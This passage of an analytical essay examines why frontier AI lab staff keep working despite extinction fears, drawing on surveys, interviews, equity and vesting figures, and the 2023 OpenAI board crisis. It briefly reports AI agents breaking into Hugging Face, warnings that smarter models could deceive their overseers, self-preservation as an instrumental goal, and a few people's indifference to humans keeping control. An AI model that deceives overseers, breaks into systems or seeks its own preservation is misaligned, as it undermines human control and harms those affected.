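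In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They argue that such questions treat researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, hide uncertainty and disagreement, and leave no room for other ideas of what the risks are. In the summer of 2024 they emailed 99,516 AI preprint authors, offered no payment, and received 4,260 usable replies. Their stated response rate of 7.6% matches the number of people who started the survey, but the usable replies came from only 4.3% of those emailed.

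In one survey, 3,718 people answered the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of these, 3.4% named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

The 3.4% for existential risk partly reflects how the team sorted the answers, with separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and loss of human agency (1.0%). Together the five categories make at most 12%, since one answer could fall into as many as three of the survey's categories and some of the answers had little to do with catastrophe. Even 12% would be a small minority, though larger than any single category.

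The two surveys are consistent. As Portfolio points out, a person can consider an extreme risk far from negligible and still worry more about other things from day to day. Grace's respondents ranked their concerns in much the same way. In 2024, 83% of them thought AI helping to spread false information, such as deepfakes, warranted substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals.

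Still, it is strange to give extinction a 10% chance and worry more about deepfakes. Many people may state the belief without feeling it, as Yudkowsky and Soares suspect. Another possible explanation, and a more charitable one, is that deepfakes are already here and people worry most about what they can see.

Most of the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues had little conflict between their work and their views on AI's risks. 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9% thought that the risks were greater. Two thirds also agreed that the people who create AI systems should be accountable for the systems' real-world impacts. That view is hard to reconcile with the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter, though respondents may have been thinking of other people's responsibility rather than their own.

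### Safety researchers, academics and industry

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a short account by the same team, presents the open answers as "the real concerns of the people building it". That goes too far, because 77% of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations. Respondents from companies were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI, and more of them named hype as their main worry (7% against 4%).

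Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, compares the groups more directly. He emailed 1,090 people, mainly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 of them answered, a response rate of 10%. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The industry group consists of engineers and researchers at companies. These are the average ratings for five of the statements:

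| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

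Safety researchers differ considerably from the other two groups, which is unsurprising because Field found most of them through a Cambridge fellowship for people who work on AI safety. The groups are also very small. Every average for safety researchers is a whole number divided by seven, and every average for industry is a whole number divided by 14, so these averages almost certainly come from seven and 14 people. The ratings varied so much that chance alone can easily shift an average over 14 people by 0.3 points, which is the entire difference between industry and academics on whether the risks are overstated.

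Field's more useful finding is that the respondents who knew least about ideas such as instrumental convergence were also the least concerned. Instrumental convergence is the idea that advanced AI models with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as preserving themselves, and 63% of all respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. Field takes the correlation as a reason to explain the concepts better, but the cause could run the other way, because people who find a worry silly will not read much about it. If ignorance does keep concern low, concern should be higher at frontier labs, where employees have colleagues who study these problems. That would agree with Marks's impression of Anthropic, though no survey confirms it.

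### The 82% who kept quiet

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. As reasons, 42% named fear that the industry would blacklist them, and 40% named fear of losing equity or vesting.

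The figures come from Movchan Agency, a marketing agency, and deserve very little weight. "AI workers" could mean pretraining researchers at OpenAI or people who sell chatbots to small businesses. The sample size and recruitment method are unknown, so nobody can tell which group the 82% describes. The question was also broader than the headline, since it covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety. An engineer who didn't mention that a product gets dates wrong would be counted as having stayed silent.

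Another of the agency's results suggests that it may have reached an unusual group. According to Mousicos, 72% of the respondents said they would personally support a memorandum to pause AI capability, about twice the share of conference authors who preferred a slower pace in 2024. Opinion may have changed since then, or people in industry may be much keener on a pause than academics. But company researchers in the survey by O'Donovan's team were more inclined than others to say that the public worries too much, which makes the second explanation less likely.

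Even if the numbers were sound, they would explain why people keep quiet, not why they stay. Fear of losing shares fits the explanation that people stay for the money. Fear of being blacklisted shows only that they want to keep working in AI, which could be for the pay, the prestige, the work itself or the chance to make AI safer.

### What the surveys leave out

We found no survey that both samples staff at frontier labs and asks them why they do the work. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports the views of 524 conference authors on which work is acceptable. They overwhelmingly opposed AI researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, and objected less to other military work such as logistics. These answers give some indication of what work they would refuse, but not of why they chose their own jobs. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg,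 Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes the personality traits and opinions of about 125 alignment researchers, whose reasons for working in AI may differ from those of a pretraining team.

Researchers have surveyed scientists in other fields about their motives, and interviews with AI lab insiders give reasons but don't show how common each one is. Motivated reasoning can distort people's accounts of their own motives, so hypothetical choices would reveal more about lab staff than direct questions. Researchers could ask staff how large a pay cut they would accept to keep working with the strongest models, whether they would vote for a verified pause that bound every lab, and what they think would happen to their project if they left. Labs could run such a survey now, but employees would have to believe that their managers could not trace the answers.

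## What insiders say about their reasons

Jasmine Sun, a journalist in San Francisco, has been asking researchers at the frontier labs why they build something they expect to do harm. She described the project to Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview recorded on June 4, 2026 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. Sun talked with friends, acquaintances and strangers for an hour each, asking for their broad views on AI and how hopeful they were. The conversations were off the record, so the researchers could answer without worrying how it would look next to their names. Sun doesn't say how many people she interviewed, and she already knew some of them, so she can show which reasons researchers give but not how common each one is.

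She asked them what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school. Almost all of them, whatever their politics, said they had no idea. Most people she knows in the industry expect mass job losses within a few years, and she says it is also not unusual for people at the labs to believe that AI has something like a 10% chance of killing everybody. So she also asked why they were doing the work, and whether that felt dissonant.

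### What researchers told Sun

Sun thinks the most common answer is optimism. These researchers acknowledge the risks, but they expect AI to cure all diseases, make people immortal and produce goods so cheaply that nobody needs a job. She thinks this vision sincerely inspires many of them, and that they will put up with a few bad years, or take a gamble, to reach it.

Many also think that technology follows a fixed path, so somebody will build superintelligence whatever they do. Sun calls this techno-determinism. She sketches a worried researcher at Anthropic who reasons that OpenAI, xAI and Google would carry on if Anthropic left the race, that he could at least make the product safer by taking part, and that he "might as well get my bag", meaning make his money. Like replaceability, determinism does not explain why he works there without a further motive, which here is the wish to help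 or to be rich. Another motive might be curiosity. If Anyone Builds It quotes Elon Musk, who said in June 2025 that AI was coming whether he built it or not, so he would rather take part than watch, and that even if it went badly he would like to be alive to see it. Musk runs a lab, so his choices differ from an employee's, but an employee could be just as curious.

Sun also found people who feared ending up in a "permanent underclass" of those who own no part of the AI economy and can never work their way up because labour has lost its value. Her New York Times article on the idea went viral, according to Truex in *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*. Sun calls the phrase an edgy joke that few people believe literally, but she has talked with many young workers who sought jobs at AI labs because of the worry behind it. A friend of hers, a doctoral student at Berkeley, told her that about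 half of her cohort had decided to finish early to join AI labs and had chosen their dissertation topics with that in mind. Sun has also watched independent writers and policy advocates leave for the labs.

This fear makes the money explanation more plausible for people who take the danger seriously. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% still sees a 90% chance of surviving, and if wages are worthless in that future, the shares matter a great deal. Believing in very powerful AI therefore makes lab shares more attractive, and even a fairly high estimate of the extinction risk hardly reduces their appeal. If this is why people join, they should have less reason to work at the labs once anyone can buy the shares on the stock market, although few people could buy as many as an employee receives.

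A smaller group is indifferent to whether humans stay in charge, or would prefer that they did not. Sun calls their views "successionist-lite". At a conference workshop, one man told her that everyone there worried about what would happen to humans, while he worried more about "what if the monkeys are still running the show?", meaning people. If Anyone Builds It gives two famous examples. Google's co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. Someone who holds this view can believe the technology endangers humans and see no conflict in building it. Sun stresses that the view is uncommon inside the labs, so it explains why only a small number of employees do this work.

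Qureshi suspected much of this was posturing by "tech bros". Sun agreed that some of it was hyperbole, but she sees such jokes as a "release valve" for things people feel they cannot say outright. She takes the underclass joke seriously because people have changed jobs over it. She reports no similar behaviour for the remark about monkeys, which may have been only talk.

### "Doomer" as an insult

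In much of Silicon Valley, "doomer" is an insult for a pessimist who would have voted against the Industrial Revolution. Sun says it is used mainly by investors and start-up founders and has less force at the labs, where many people are doomers themselves. She also describes a fashion for "vice signaling", in which young founders try to look bold by seeming careless. One start-up, Mechanize, advertises that it will automate all human labour, and another, Cluely, tells its customers to cheat on everything. She worries that this keeps impressionable people out of safety work.

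Technical safety research seems better protected from ridicule. Sun points out that warnings from famous researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton have given the field standing among technical people, and that a safety researcher can live with some mockery from the investor Marc Andreessen if colleagues respect the work. Mockery hurts more in policy and journalism, where jobs pay less and people who talk about extinction have fewer allies. If that is right, a worried person who cares about status does better inside a lab than outside one, and the respect of peers gives even safety researchers a reason to stay.

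Fear of looking foolish kept lab staff quiet in public. In a New York Times article on the aftermath of Jacob Coxon's resignation, republished in The Irish Times, Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, said people had been very scared of seeming too alarmist. When Coxon spoke out, an Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Within days, several researchers at other labs went public with their fears. Admitting fear had probably become less embarrassing, since it is unlikely that they all became afraid that week. Their earlier silence is therefore poor evidence that they were unconcerned.

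In September 2026, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies what AI models can do and what drives their behaviour, published filmed interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's Czech article about the series, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more and calls his own figure absurdly high.

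The twelve interviewees are not typical. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, and acknowledges that those who agreed mostly had something to say and that safety teams are over-represented. It had recorded 22 interviews and published 12. It also says it broadly agrees with Coxon. The interviewees therefore have the easiest answer to why they stay, and a pretraining researcher might give a different one.

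### The case for taking part

Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* reports Nanda as saying that he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the existential risk, and that the companies would not stop building just because he left. These claims are compatible because his safety research may be hard to replace even if his departure would not slow down capabilities work at all. A capabilities researcher would find it harder to make both claims.

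He has also said what would make him leave, which makes his answer more useful than a general statement of concern. But he judges for himself whether that condition is met, and safety research seldom produces a result that would force him to say it had failed.

People who defend working at a lab often say that nobody can make a dangerous technology safe from a distance. A psychology professor writing in Down To Earth compares AI to a spacecraft, saying that engineers can study its safety from the ground but cannot really test it without going to space. The professor is less comfortable with how OpenAI applies the idea, which is to release each model and learn from its problems. The article likens this to walking as close as possible to a cliff edge to see what the jump would be like.

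This method works for failures that people survive. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, researchers could reconstruct what had happened and learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares object that aligning a superintelligence would have to succeed on the first try. Someone inside a lab would reply that smaller failures teach something about the large one, which is true if a much more capable model fails in similar ways. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* reports that one researcher told Axios that models smarter than people could trick them, so many current safety methods would stop working.

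Outsiders can also study dangerous models up close, but only if they have access to them. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation. Outsiders who depend on an invitation can't count on getting one when the findings might be worse.

In November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, to help write Anthropic's description of how its model Claude should think and behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, he considered the existential risk substantial and supported restraint on capabilities. He argued that working inside a lab might still be the most useful thing he could do for AI safety, though he said he was uncertain. He notes that he showed the essay to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, and that he speaks only for himself.

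Carlsmith helps his case by naming a task, because one can then ask who would otherwise do it. Anthropic would certainly have found somebody. Sun observes that most people in capabilities work also want aligned models, partly because unaligned ones are very hard to sell. A better-behaved Claude earns more, and the income pays for the next model. So Carlsmith's work counts in his favour only where customers would not have paid for it, such as making Claude behave well in situations that no customer sees. It is hard even for him to tell whether this outweighs the help he gives the business.

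He also foresaw that money might affect his judgement. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares fall, but admitted that his incentives might still be distorted. A reader replied that somebody whose job includes judging whether a model is safe to train further should not own shares that would lose value if they judged it unsafe. This is a strong objection, and it applies to nearly everyone who does safety work at a lab.

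The hope that careful people will change a lab from within has some support. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin says he thinks objecting staff and outside critics have achieved a remarkable amount with modest effort. He says this is because many people in the companies want to do the right thing, and because the companies fear that staff who conclude they work for "the bad guys" will leave and put off new recruits. Some people also argue that colleagues at a lab are easier to persuade than policymakers, because they already accept that some people sincerely believe in the danger.

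But wanting to keep this kind of influence can stop employees from using it. In 2024 the consultancy Gladstone AI wrote a report for the US State Department after speaking with more than 200 experts, including lab employees. Its chief executive, Jeremie Harris, said in TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* that many of those who shared concerns privately expected to lose their say in later key decisions if they blew the whistle publicly. Staying quiet for that reason is reasonable once, but an employee who does so before every decision never affects any of them.

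There are also signs that employees' good intentions have limited influence on their companies. The blogger thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, grants that Anthropic works hard on its safety culture but has met people there who assume they will muddle through because they are more competent than the other labs. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, about as suitable a job for a careful person as a lab offers. He resigned because he thought the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", though he is not especially worried about extinction. In November 2026, Axios spoke with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, reports that rank-and-file staff had begun to suspect their leaders of caring too much about winning.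 Some researchers wanted all new training to stop. Others were confident that people would always be able to control AI, so for them building it involves no contradiction.

Wiblin's own example is Anthropic, the lab where the argument about careful people should be strongest. The company had been circulating a draft federal AI law that would let the government halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to a single court. Each order would expire after 45 days, and states would lose their power to stop a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Wiblin thinks this would make it very hard for governments to stop a model. Anthropic might answer that a weak federal law is better than none, but employees who joined so that a careful company would help write good rules have reason to be disappointed.

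The remaining argument is that the benefits justify the risk. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence ended all death on the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, each year of delay would mean 60 million more deaths, or 0.75% of the 8 billion people alive. A year's delay would therefore save lives on balance if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Somebody who puts the risk at 10%, and thinks another year of safety research would bring it down to 9%, should want the delay. Counting future generations would make the case for waiting much stronger.

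Researchers who hope to become immortal themselves have even less reason to hurry if they are young. A 30-year-old in a rich country has roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying within the year, so waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by just over 0.1 percentage points. Hope for the benefits can therefore justify building superintelligence at some point, but not as fast as possible, except for people who think extra time would hardly make it safer.

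### Hinton's excuse

When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, he told the New York Times that he consoled himself about his work with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have," as Fortune (2023) reported. When people asked him why he worked on something dangerous, he used to paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer's remark about going ahead with whatever is "technically sweet", according to The Week's *Geoffrey Hinton*.

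Hinton calls the replaceability argument an excuse and a consolation, so he does not seem to claim that it ever motivated him. It is also a rather weak excuse in his case. His research goes back to the 1980s, when few people expected much from neural networks, and without him somebody else might have made the same advances considerably later. His remark about sweetness is better evidence of what drove him. It fits the job satisfaction explanation, and he had little reason to invent it because it does not flatter him.

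But Hinton's position differed from that of someone joining a frontier lab today. In December 2024 he said he felt no guilty regret, which he defined as regret for something one knew at the time to be wrong. "In the same circumstances, I would do the same again," he said in CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024). He did wish he had thought about safety earlier, because superintelligence was coming faster than he had expected. His career shows that interesting work can keep a person from thinking much about a distant danger. It is weaker evidence that interesting work would keep him in the job once the danger seemed close, since by then he was leaving.

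### What a signature shows

"Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter that asked the US government for help with tools to pace AI, had more than 1,200 signatures a day after publication (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". But the article in Down To Earth presents the letter as a call for a slowdown, and other readers may have understood it that way too.

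Signing was safe for employees because leaders at their companies signed too. The signatories included Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, several of the company's other co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

In a hypothetical lab, half the staff would really back a slowdown that bound every company, and half would not. If 90% of the backers and 60% of the others sign a statement of support that they lose nothing by signing, backers make up 60% of the signers, compared with 50% of the staff. If signing cost a month's pay, perhaps 40% of the backers and 5% of the others would do it, and backers would make up 89% of the signers. The numbers are invented, but signatures are weak evidence of people's real views whenever they can sign without losing anything.

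The letter still does some good by showing each signer that many colleagues at rival labs are uneasy too, which helps if the labs are in a stag hunt. Two people told the New York Times that the companies fear antitrust trouble if they agree on a slowdown among themselves, which is a practical reason for addressing the government.

By September some employees wanted more than tools. Six people told the newspaper that AI workers were urging top executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards. Some staff joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed and the private AI safety chat groups they belonged to. The joke suggests they knew the earlier letters had changed little.

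Two days after Coxon's resignation, former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. Its organisers want stronger safeguards and want to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin suggested that AI company employees might be asking whether to leave, and encouraged those who stayed to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

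That leverage depends mostly on how many employees act together, since a lab would struggle to replace several hundred people at once. A coalition could collect conditional pledges, in which each person promises to stop capabilities work if, say, 500 colleagues promise the same. Nobody would have to risk their job alone. Employees who feel trapped should be glad to sign, while those who only say they feel trapped would probably find an excuse not to.

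According to SMARTmania, Irving told Reuters that companies overestimate how far stopping is purely a coordination problem, and that they could simply stop on their own. He may be right, but this is easier to say now that he no longer works at either of the labs that once employed him.

### Whether they mean it

Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's viewers that they should certainly distrust what she says, because the lab pays her. Her salary is a reason for suspicion, but if talk of extinction were only marketing, employees would say something different in private, and what is known of their private conversations suggests that they don't. Sun's researchers voiced their fears off the record. Anthropic staff had been saying in a group chat what Coxon said in public. Lab employees told Harris about similar worries in confidence in 2024, and his impression was that the people who followed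 the risks most closely were often the most concerned, which is consistent with what Samuel Marks wrote about Anthropic two years later.

Sun thinks some executives only pretend to care about safety. They may talk about it a great deal, she says, because many of the best researchers care about it and would not otherwise join. This would make no sense as a way to recruit unless a good number of those researchers were sincere, so insincerity among executives is evidence of sincerity among their staff. Sun adds that such talk later damaged the companies with the wider public, who heard the same executives say that everybody might die.

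Anthropic has now also warned investors of "existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for its stock market listing, according to Tom's Hardware. Companies write the risk factors section of a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, and lawyers tend to include everything they can think of, so the entry shows only that somebody thought the risk worth mentioning.

People who work on AI can sincerely call it dangerous without feeling the danger. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, Yudkowsky and Soares offer two possible explanations. The first is that people in AI have become used to extreme risk, as anaesthetists once did. By the 1950s, between 1 and 10 in every 10,000 of anaesthetists' patients died. The rate stayed roughly level for more than two decades despite extensive study, then fell about a hundredfold once doctors adopted some simple monitoring standards. The doctors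 had known the deaths were real, but had come to see a certain number of them as normal.

The other account is that AI researchers and executives never fully believed in the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares borrow the economist Bryan Caplan's phrase "missing mood" to describe the absence of horror in people who say AI will probably end the world but there will be great companies in the meantime. They guess that such people would feel stupid dismissing the arguments entirely, and that joking about the end of the world lets them seem both visionary and unworried. They add that anyone who truly believed in 2015 that AI would cause a catastrophe would not have founded an AI company, and that the field's leaders are therefore people who had found a way to feel fine about it. Employees also chose to join these companies, so they may have been selected in the same way.

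When insiders describe the danger without seeming distressed, their calm is weaker evidence of disbelief than it seems. Oncologists discuss death calmly and fully believe in it. Whether people act on their belief matters more, and in that respect anaesthetists are a more worrying comparison, because they accepted that patients were dying under anaesthesia and still took decades to buy better monitors.

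At least some insiders do come to feel the danger they believe in. Coxon described his decision to leave as a gradual emotional process in which "eventually it kind of snapped". Bilal Chughtai, who worked on safety at Google DeepMind, left in September 2026 and wrote that time to avoid the outcome might be running out (Wright, 2026, *‘Runaway Industrialization’ Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns*). Because both men left, their cases are little evidence of how many former colleagues believe in the danger but don't yet feel it. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves doubt that all of their psychological explanation is necessary. They write that people have often done harmful things that brought them money and acclaim when the harm was obscure and easy to excuse.

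### The motives people admit to

The people Palisade interviewed on camera and under their own names said they made their choices because they could reduce risk or because AI needs oversight. In the answers that SMARTmania and Punto Informatico report, only Phuong mentions money, and she gives it as a reason to distrust her. The researchers Sun spoke to off the record talked about getting their share. Sun's sample was different and probably included fewer safety specialists, so the setting may not explain the whole contrast. But this pattern is what one would expect if people mention money and status less in public.

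People asked why they do this work tend to justify it, even in private, particularly if the questioner has just mentioned the risk of catastrophe. Few would answer that they enjoy the status, though they need not be lying when they leave it out. Most have several motives at once, and motivated reasoning makes the most respectable one feel decisive. Someone with a large shareholding, a place on a famous team and a hope of making AI safer will truthfully mention the hope, but neither they nor anyone else can easily tell whether it would have been enough without the other motives.

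For this reason, an embarrassing admission usually deserves more weight than a flattering one. Hinton's remark about technical sweetness and the researcher's wish to make money are more informative than another statement of concern for humanity. People also describe other people's motives more frankly than their own. A fellow student, rather than the early leavers themselves, told Sun what half of a Berkeley cohort was doing.

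The rule has an exception in Silicon Valley, where founders advertise cheating and the replacement of all human labour, and where admitting to greed or indifference to humanity can earn admiration. A man who tells a journalist that he is tired of seeing monkeys in charge may be showing off rather than confessing.

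## Pay, shares and departures

Few employees mention money when they explain themselves in public, so their financial decisions are better evidence of its influence. Until recently, these decisions were hard to judge because lab shares had no public price. Anthropic's shares got one on November 19, 2026, when the company listed on the Nasdaq at $83 a share.

### What the shares are worth

At that price, the options and stock awards of Anthropic's 5,300 employees came to about $232 billion, or roughly $44 million each, according to *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026). An option is a right to buy a share at a price fixed in advance, and a stock award is a promise of a free share. The average is misleading because early employees hold far more than the rest. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* gives estimates from Hill.com, a marketplace for private shares, in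 which about 2,800 employees, or 53% of the staff, have more than $10 million. The median employee would therefore have a little over $10 million, about a quarter of the average. Nearly 600 would have more than $100 million, though Fore cites CNBC's figure of at least 400. Hill.com's estimates probably include shares that employees have yet to earn, since they put 96% of staff, many of them recent hires, above $1 million.

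How much employees gain from shares depends more on when they joined than on their rank. Andrew Benson, chief executive of Hill.com, told CNN that a junior employee hired in 2023 or 2024 will probably end up much richer than a senior one hired in early 2026, as Tiền Phong's *Công ty lên sàn chứng khoán, hàng nghìn nhân viên* reports. Someone who received $100,000 of shares in 2023 had about $23 million on paper by August 2026, according to Exame's *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026). Salaries are small by comparison, although base pay for staff software engineers, a senior grade, is $350,000 to $850,000 a year, according to UA.News' *Anthropic asks candidates about shares falling to zero*.

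Anthropic's shares closed their first day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.76 trillion. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that its market value has since slipped closer to $1 trillion. Part of that fall may come from counting shares differently. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that, at the offer price, the company was worth $1.5 trillion counting shares still owed to employees and others, but $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares.

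Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, and may sell another 35% after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026. For most holders, the remaining restrictions end within 180 days, by mid-May 2027. These rules give employees little reason to stay, because former employees can sell on the same terms. If many people resign in May 2027, the most likely reason will be that they wanted cash before giving up a salary.

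OpenAI is still private, so less is known. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. Two months earlier, current and former staff had sold $6.6 billion of shares in a tender offer that valued the company at $500 billion. OpenAI had allowed them to sell more than $10 billion. Those who kept their shares presumably expected them to rise. When Nolan wrote about OpenAI's own stock market listing in September, it had slipped towards 2027, with a reported target valuation of more than $1 trillion.

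### How unvested shares make leaving costly

New employees receive their promised shares gradually, as they vest. Usually none vest during an initial period called the cliff, and anyone who leaves before it ends gets nothing. After that, some vest every month or quarter. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes the schedule for the 14 million options that Anthropic's finance chief received in 2024. A quarter vested after one year, and the rest vest monthly over the next three. Employees' terms vary. Anthropic's cliff was six months for at least some staff in 2026, and OpenAI abolished its cliff for new hires in December 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal.

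Suppose an engineer got the $100,000 of shares from 2023 on the finance chief's schedule. At the August 2026 value of $23 million, her position depends on when she leaves:

| Leaves after | Keeps | Gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 11 months | nothing | $23 million |
| 12 months | $5.75 million | $17.25 million |
| 24 months | $11.5 million | $11.5 million |
| 36 months | $17.25 million | $5.75 million |
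| 48 months | $23 million | nothing |

When she joined, each month of work earned her about $2,100 in shares. By her third anniversary, each month earned her about $480,000, more than some of her senior colleagues made in salary in a year. The amount grew because the shares she had not yet earned rose in price, not because Anthropic decided to pay her more. The table's last row is too simple, because companies usually grant new shares every year or so, and an employee who leaves usually gives up some that she has not yet earned.

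Stock options in a private company can also keep employees from leaving, because those who leave often have to exercise them within a few months. That means paying for the shares and perhaps owing tax on a gain they can't yet turn into cash. Tender offers ease that problem. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that in April 2026, current and former Anthropic employees and other holders sold about 180 million shares at $25.91 each in a tender offer the company arranged. Shares sold for $1 million then would have been worth $3.2 million at the listing price seven months later.

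Judging by Anthropic's filings, its employees would give up roughly $155 billion, an average of $29 million each, if they all resigned at once. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* reports that on the day of the listing they held 1.03 billion unvested stock awards, which they had not yet worked long enough to keep. At $83 a share, these are worth about $85 billion. Employees also held options on 1.77 billion shares at an average exercise price of $2.91. About 49% of the options by value had not vested at the end of June. If that was still true in November, the unvested options were worth roughly another $69 billion. Together, the unvested awards and options make up about two thirds of the value of all the employees' awards and options. The proportion is high because the company is new. It had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so at least four in five of the present staff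 have joined since then.

These figures make money a plausible reason for staying at Anthropic, but they overstate the cost of moving to a competitor. A rival lab that badly wants an employee can replace the shares she gives up, while a university or small non-profit cannot. Vesting therefore makes it expensive to leave the industry but fairly cheap to change labs, at least for people other labs want.

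Shares can also give employees an altruistic reason to stay. Anthropic employees hired before May 17, 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity, and the company adds three times as much, Mint reports. Later hires can pledge up to a quarter, which the company matches one to one. The engineer in the table, with a year to go, could turn half of her last $5.75 million into $11.5 million for charity if the match covers it. At $5,000 a life, that would save 2,300 people. By the earlier arithmetic, she would save more lives by staying and donating than by leaving if the company replaces 99% of her work, but fewer if it replaces only 90%.

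Anthropic tries to find out what motivates the people it hires. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews*, reports that one applicant was asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Candidates can easily guess the answer Anthropic hopes for, and some pay thousands of dollars for coaching before their interviews. Dario Amodei's doubts are more informative, because he knows far more about the company's employees than any outsider does. A source told Mills that Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

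### The week OpenAI's staff threatened to leave

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board belonged to a non-profit and owed its duty to humanity, not to investors. Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might resign and follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and stepped down. Microsoft's technology chief promised them jobs at matching pay. Altman returned five days after his dismissal.

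At the time, the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a tender offer for employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead after he returned. The staff therefore had a large financial reason to want him back, and people often cite this as the clearest case of employees putting money before the mission.

It is unclear how far money motivated the OpenAI employees who signed the letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. The company had roughly doubled in size that year, so many signers probably had little or nothing to sell, although the value of what they had been promised still depended on OpenAI surviving. The board had given staff almost no explanation for firing Sam Altman. Signing carried little risk because Microsoft had promised them jobs, and anyone who didn't sign stood out once nine in ten colleagues had. Business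 Insider reported a few weeks later that some employees had felt pressure to sign and that few wanted to work for Microsoft. Loyalty, anger at the board, and fear for their projects or their shares were all reasons to sign, so we can't tell from the letter which of them mattered most.

Most of OpenAI's staff signed the letter, which included a complaint that the board had told the company's leaders that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The signers treated this as proof that the board was unfit, but to someone who believes the technology might kill everyone, it is a reasonable thing for a safety-minded board to say.

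In 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how much leverage they have when they act together. They organised over a weekend, without a union, and got the board to reverse its decision to fire Sam Altman. Nobody has since managed anything similar to slow a lab down. Part of the reason may be that OpenAI's staff were defending what they already had, and Microsoft was ready to employ them all.

### Giving up shares in order to speak

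OpenAI employees who resigned before the summer of 2024 could lose equity that had already vested if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the agreement barred departing staff for life from criticising the company and from mentioning that the agreement existed. Company documents also allowed OpenAI to exclude former employees from tender offers, which would have left them with shares they could not sell.

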